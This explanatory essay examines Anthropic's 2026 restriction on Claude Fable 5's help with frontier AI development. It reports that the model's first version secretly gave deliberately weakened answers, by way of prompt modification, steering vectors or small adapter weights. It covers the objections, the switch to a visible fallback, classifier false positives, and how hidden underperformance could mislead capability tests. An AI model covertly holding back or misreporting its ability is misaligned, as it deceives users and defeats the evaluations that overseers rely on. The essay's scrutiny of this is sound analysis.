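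These classifiers seem hard to defeat. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a safeguard, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. But these results are for cyberattacks, where a harmful request is easier to recognise than one about building AI, so we can't infer from them how well a classifier would protect AI research.

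### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic also applied a limit to AI development, and its first version operated secretly. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, but has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, describes both models' tests and safeguards. Anthropic revised it two days later, but *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote for Interconnects on the day of the release, preserves the original paragraph.

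Anthropic gave safety as its reason. It said it worried about accelerating other developers whose systems might pose risks similar to those of its own systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe these risks were. It added that recent models could speed up their own development, and that its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. It argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

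The limit covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were building pre-training pipelines or the infrastructure for training on many machines, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would give weaker help with these requests without telling the user, but for requests about cybersecurity, biology and distillation, users would see that a different model had answered.

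Anthropic named three methods for weakening the answers. One was to modify the prompt before the model processed it. Another was to use a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state to push its behaviour in a chosen direction:

h′ = h + s·v

where h is the original state, v is the steering vector and s sets the strength of the push. The remaining method was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of additional weights. In a common version, the original table of weights W stays fixed and the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables. For a table with 12,288 rows and columns, as in GPT-3's attention layers, B and A might have eight columns and eight rows respectively. They would then contain about 197,000 numbers, or 0.13% as many as W. Additional weights this small are easy to switch on for some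 requests and off for others.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The affected requests would have received deliberately weakened answers.

The measure was therefore public, but easy to miss. Fortune (2026) described it as a paragraph buried in a 319-page document. Anthropic's launch announcement explained the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation but did not mention this measure.

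In a chapter on the welfare of its models, Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes of the methods also caused repeated failures of reasoning, with signs of what it called apparent distress. It reported no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. The failures suggest that it is hard to weaken one kind of knowledge inside a running model without side effects.

### Objections and a reversal

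Criticism began within hours of the release. Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to restrict its product. The visible safeguards seemed oversensitive to him, but he had no fundamental objection to them. In Interconnects, he objected to the deception, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI". He feared that a later model might silently manipulate a workplace whose activities it judged unsafe.

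Anthropic's system card supports this objection. It lists undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers among the ways a misaligned model could do serious harm. The hidden safeguard deliberately did something similar on a small scale. A model that gives weak help on its developer's instructions is different from one that sabotages work for its own reasons, but the user couldn't tell which had happened.

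Lambert also asked why AI development didn't get a visible classifier like the other topics. He thought the inconsistency made the measure look like a way to protect Anthropic's market position. He pointed out that the few users affected would include people outside the leading companies who help the public understand AI. Lambert builds models himself and wrote that he could no longer trust the best available one for his own work.

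Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, attacked the reasoning about speed. In a post that Fortune quoted, he proposed that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing, because the leader couldn't use its model to get further ahead and the others would only be catching up.

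Howard's proposal exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position, because the company uses its best models extensively in its own research, so keeping them from rivals slows only the rivals. But his alternative would not stop progress for long, since a rival that caught up could use its own work to pass the leader, until it became the leader and had to stop too. Open access would also help the careless developers Anthropic said it was worried about.

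On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's apology and explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests wrongly flagged). It now considered choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

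The explanation is plausible, because someone who can see each block can learn where the limits are. In the revised system card, Anthropic says that it prioritised the robustness and coverage of its classifiers to launch quickly, and would work on their precision later. Making the blocks visible may therefore have denied some researchers Fable 5's answers to requests that the hidden version would have left alone, although they would at least know they had been blocked.

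The change only partly satisfied the critics. In a note added to his article, Lambert praised the quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction on AI development altogether. According to Fortune, the company kept it partly because its terms of service ban competing models.

### The rules since September

The visible restriction is still in place and now also applies to another model. According to a footnote late in the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the model with fallback to Claude Opus 5 for blocks related to AI research and development. Readers could easily miss this restriction because the card's opening pages mention only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields.

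Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, confirms this. It lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM [large language model] development tasks" among the requests that may be switched to another model. The examples are infrastructure for training on many machines, AI chip design, and writing kernels (low-level programs that each make a chip perform one operation efficiently) for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic doesn't say which chips it means, but a developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's chips because of export controls would need such kernels for whatever chips it used instead.

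Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, has similar classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that flagged requests go to Opus 5, which has no such restriction.

| Model | What happens to a flagged request about frontier AI development |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 at its release on 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer without notice |
| Fable 5 after the change in June | Opus 4.8 answers, and the user sees a notice |
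| Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 answers (in Anthropic's tests), and the user sees a notice |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 answers, and the user sees a notice |
| Opus 5 | No classifier for this topic |

For companies that build their own software on Claude, the request instead fails by default, and the reply includes a label for the category of the refusal. They can then choose to have another model answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the documentation for these customers, warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the label.

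The classifiers check everything the model processes, including the user's messages, files, search results and notes from earlier conversations. A researcher could therefore trigger a block by asking for a summary of a paper about large training runs. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

Anthropic also charges for requests that are blocked under this category before the model writes anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request containing 100,000 tokens of code would cost $1, plus the cost of the fallback answer.

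### How much a fallback takes away

When a fallback gives a malicious actor a weaker model's answer, the actor loses at most the difference in ability between that model and the stronger one. That difference can be large on well-defined experiments. In Prime Intellect's training contest, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 54% for Opus 5. The results also suggest that the classifiers let through a good deal of small-scale training work.

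The difference may be much smaller for the work of running a large laboratory. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that the company's engineers later solved. This requires something close to the practical knowledge that papers tend to leave out. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, scored slightly worse than Opus 5. The company suspects the result is partly an artifact of the test, because Mythos 5.1 carried out shorter investigations and staff found it somewhat more useful in practice. Even so, a user whose request falls back to Opus 5 would have a capable assistant for this kind of problem.

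The independent evaluator METR found a clearer advantage for Mythos 5.1 in a low-budget version of the training contest, where it did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR thought it was still below expert level at research that requires judgement, and unlikely to reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Restricting such a model would withhold useful help, but anyone with a computing cluster could still proceed without it.

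The choice of topics also makes the safeguard better suited to slowing well-funded competitors than to stopping small malicious groups. Infrastructure for training on many machines and the design of AI chips matter to companies and states that can afford thousands of chips. Few people have the unwritten know-how in these areas, so a model that supplied it could help a well-funded newcomer a great deal. A small malicious group would more likely take an open-weight model and train it further for a harmful purpose, which none of Anthropic's published examples covers.

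### False positives and independent testing

Anthropic says that false positives are rarer for AI development, biology and distillation than for its other categories, but its help pages give no figures. Even with a low false positive rate, most blocks can be mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every million requests concern frontier development, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.02% of the other requests, or about 200. It would flag about 290 requests per million, close to the 0.03% that Anthropic estimated for its hidden version, and more than two thirds of those requests would be harmless. Any classifier that looks for something rare has the same difficulty.

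Mistakes will also affect some researchers more than others. A biologist or security specialist with a legitimate need can apply for fewer restrictions through one of Anthropic's verification programmes. The company's help pages describe no such programme for people who study how models are trained, only a way to send feedback. A classifier may confuse a university group working on efficient training with a competitor.

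Safeguards can change what outside testers measure. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. Fable 5's score of 84.3% therefore reflects the combined performance of two models. The less restricted Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Testers can use the notices to count and report the fallbacks.

The hidden version would have given testers no such warning. On tests like RECLAIM and PaperBench, a model that secretly held back could have seemed less capable than it was. Governments and researchers rely on such tests to judge how soon AI might automate its own development, so a hidden safeguard could have concealed the danger that worried Anthropic.

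METR avoided this problem with Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic gave it direct access for ten working days. Such private access can work well, but the company chooses who gets it. Independent researchers it doesn't choose have to test the restricted product.

Fallbacks can also make answers slightly less safe. When Anthropic ran its standard behaviour tests on Fable 5.1 with all the classifiers active, several scores got a little worse because the older models that took over behaved less well. The company considers the effect minor and notes that the weaker models are also less able to cause harm.

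### Whose interest the limit serves

Anthropic explains the restriction differently across its documents. The system card emphasises the danger of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. The documentation for business customers defines the category as help with "the development of competing AI models", which the commercial terms restrict. Even the system card, in its chapter on model welfare, calls the original measure "our competitive use safeguards".

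A company has a legitimate interest in not helping its rivals, and it may also sincerely believe that they are dangerous. But a competitor with excellent safeguards gets the same fallback as a reckless one, and Anthropic doesn't offer to lift the restriction for developers who meet a safety standard. Such an offer would be good evidence that safety was the main purpose, but somebody would have to judge the safeguards of competing companies, and Anthropic would be a poor choice for that role.

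One company's restriction also has little effect if others don't adopt it. A blocked customer can take the same request to a different company or download an open-weight model. The open-weight Kimi K3 did nearly as well as Opus 5 in Prime Intellect's contest. The best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so one company's restriction can at most delay a user until a similar model is available without it. According to Lambert, Anthropic's actions also made his peers who build open models more motivated.

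Governments could try to close this gap by making the limits apply to every AI model. Scher lists several measures for verifying a halt to AI research, including monitoring what AI models produce for signs of forbidden work and restricting chips so that they run only approved models. He notes that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. Such rules might work in large, registered data centres. But AI systems are trivial to copy, and Scher acknowledges that the smaller ones can run on ordinary consumer hardware, where inspectors would have great difficulty finding them.
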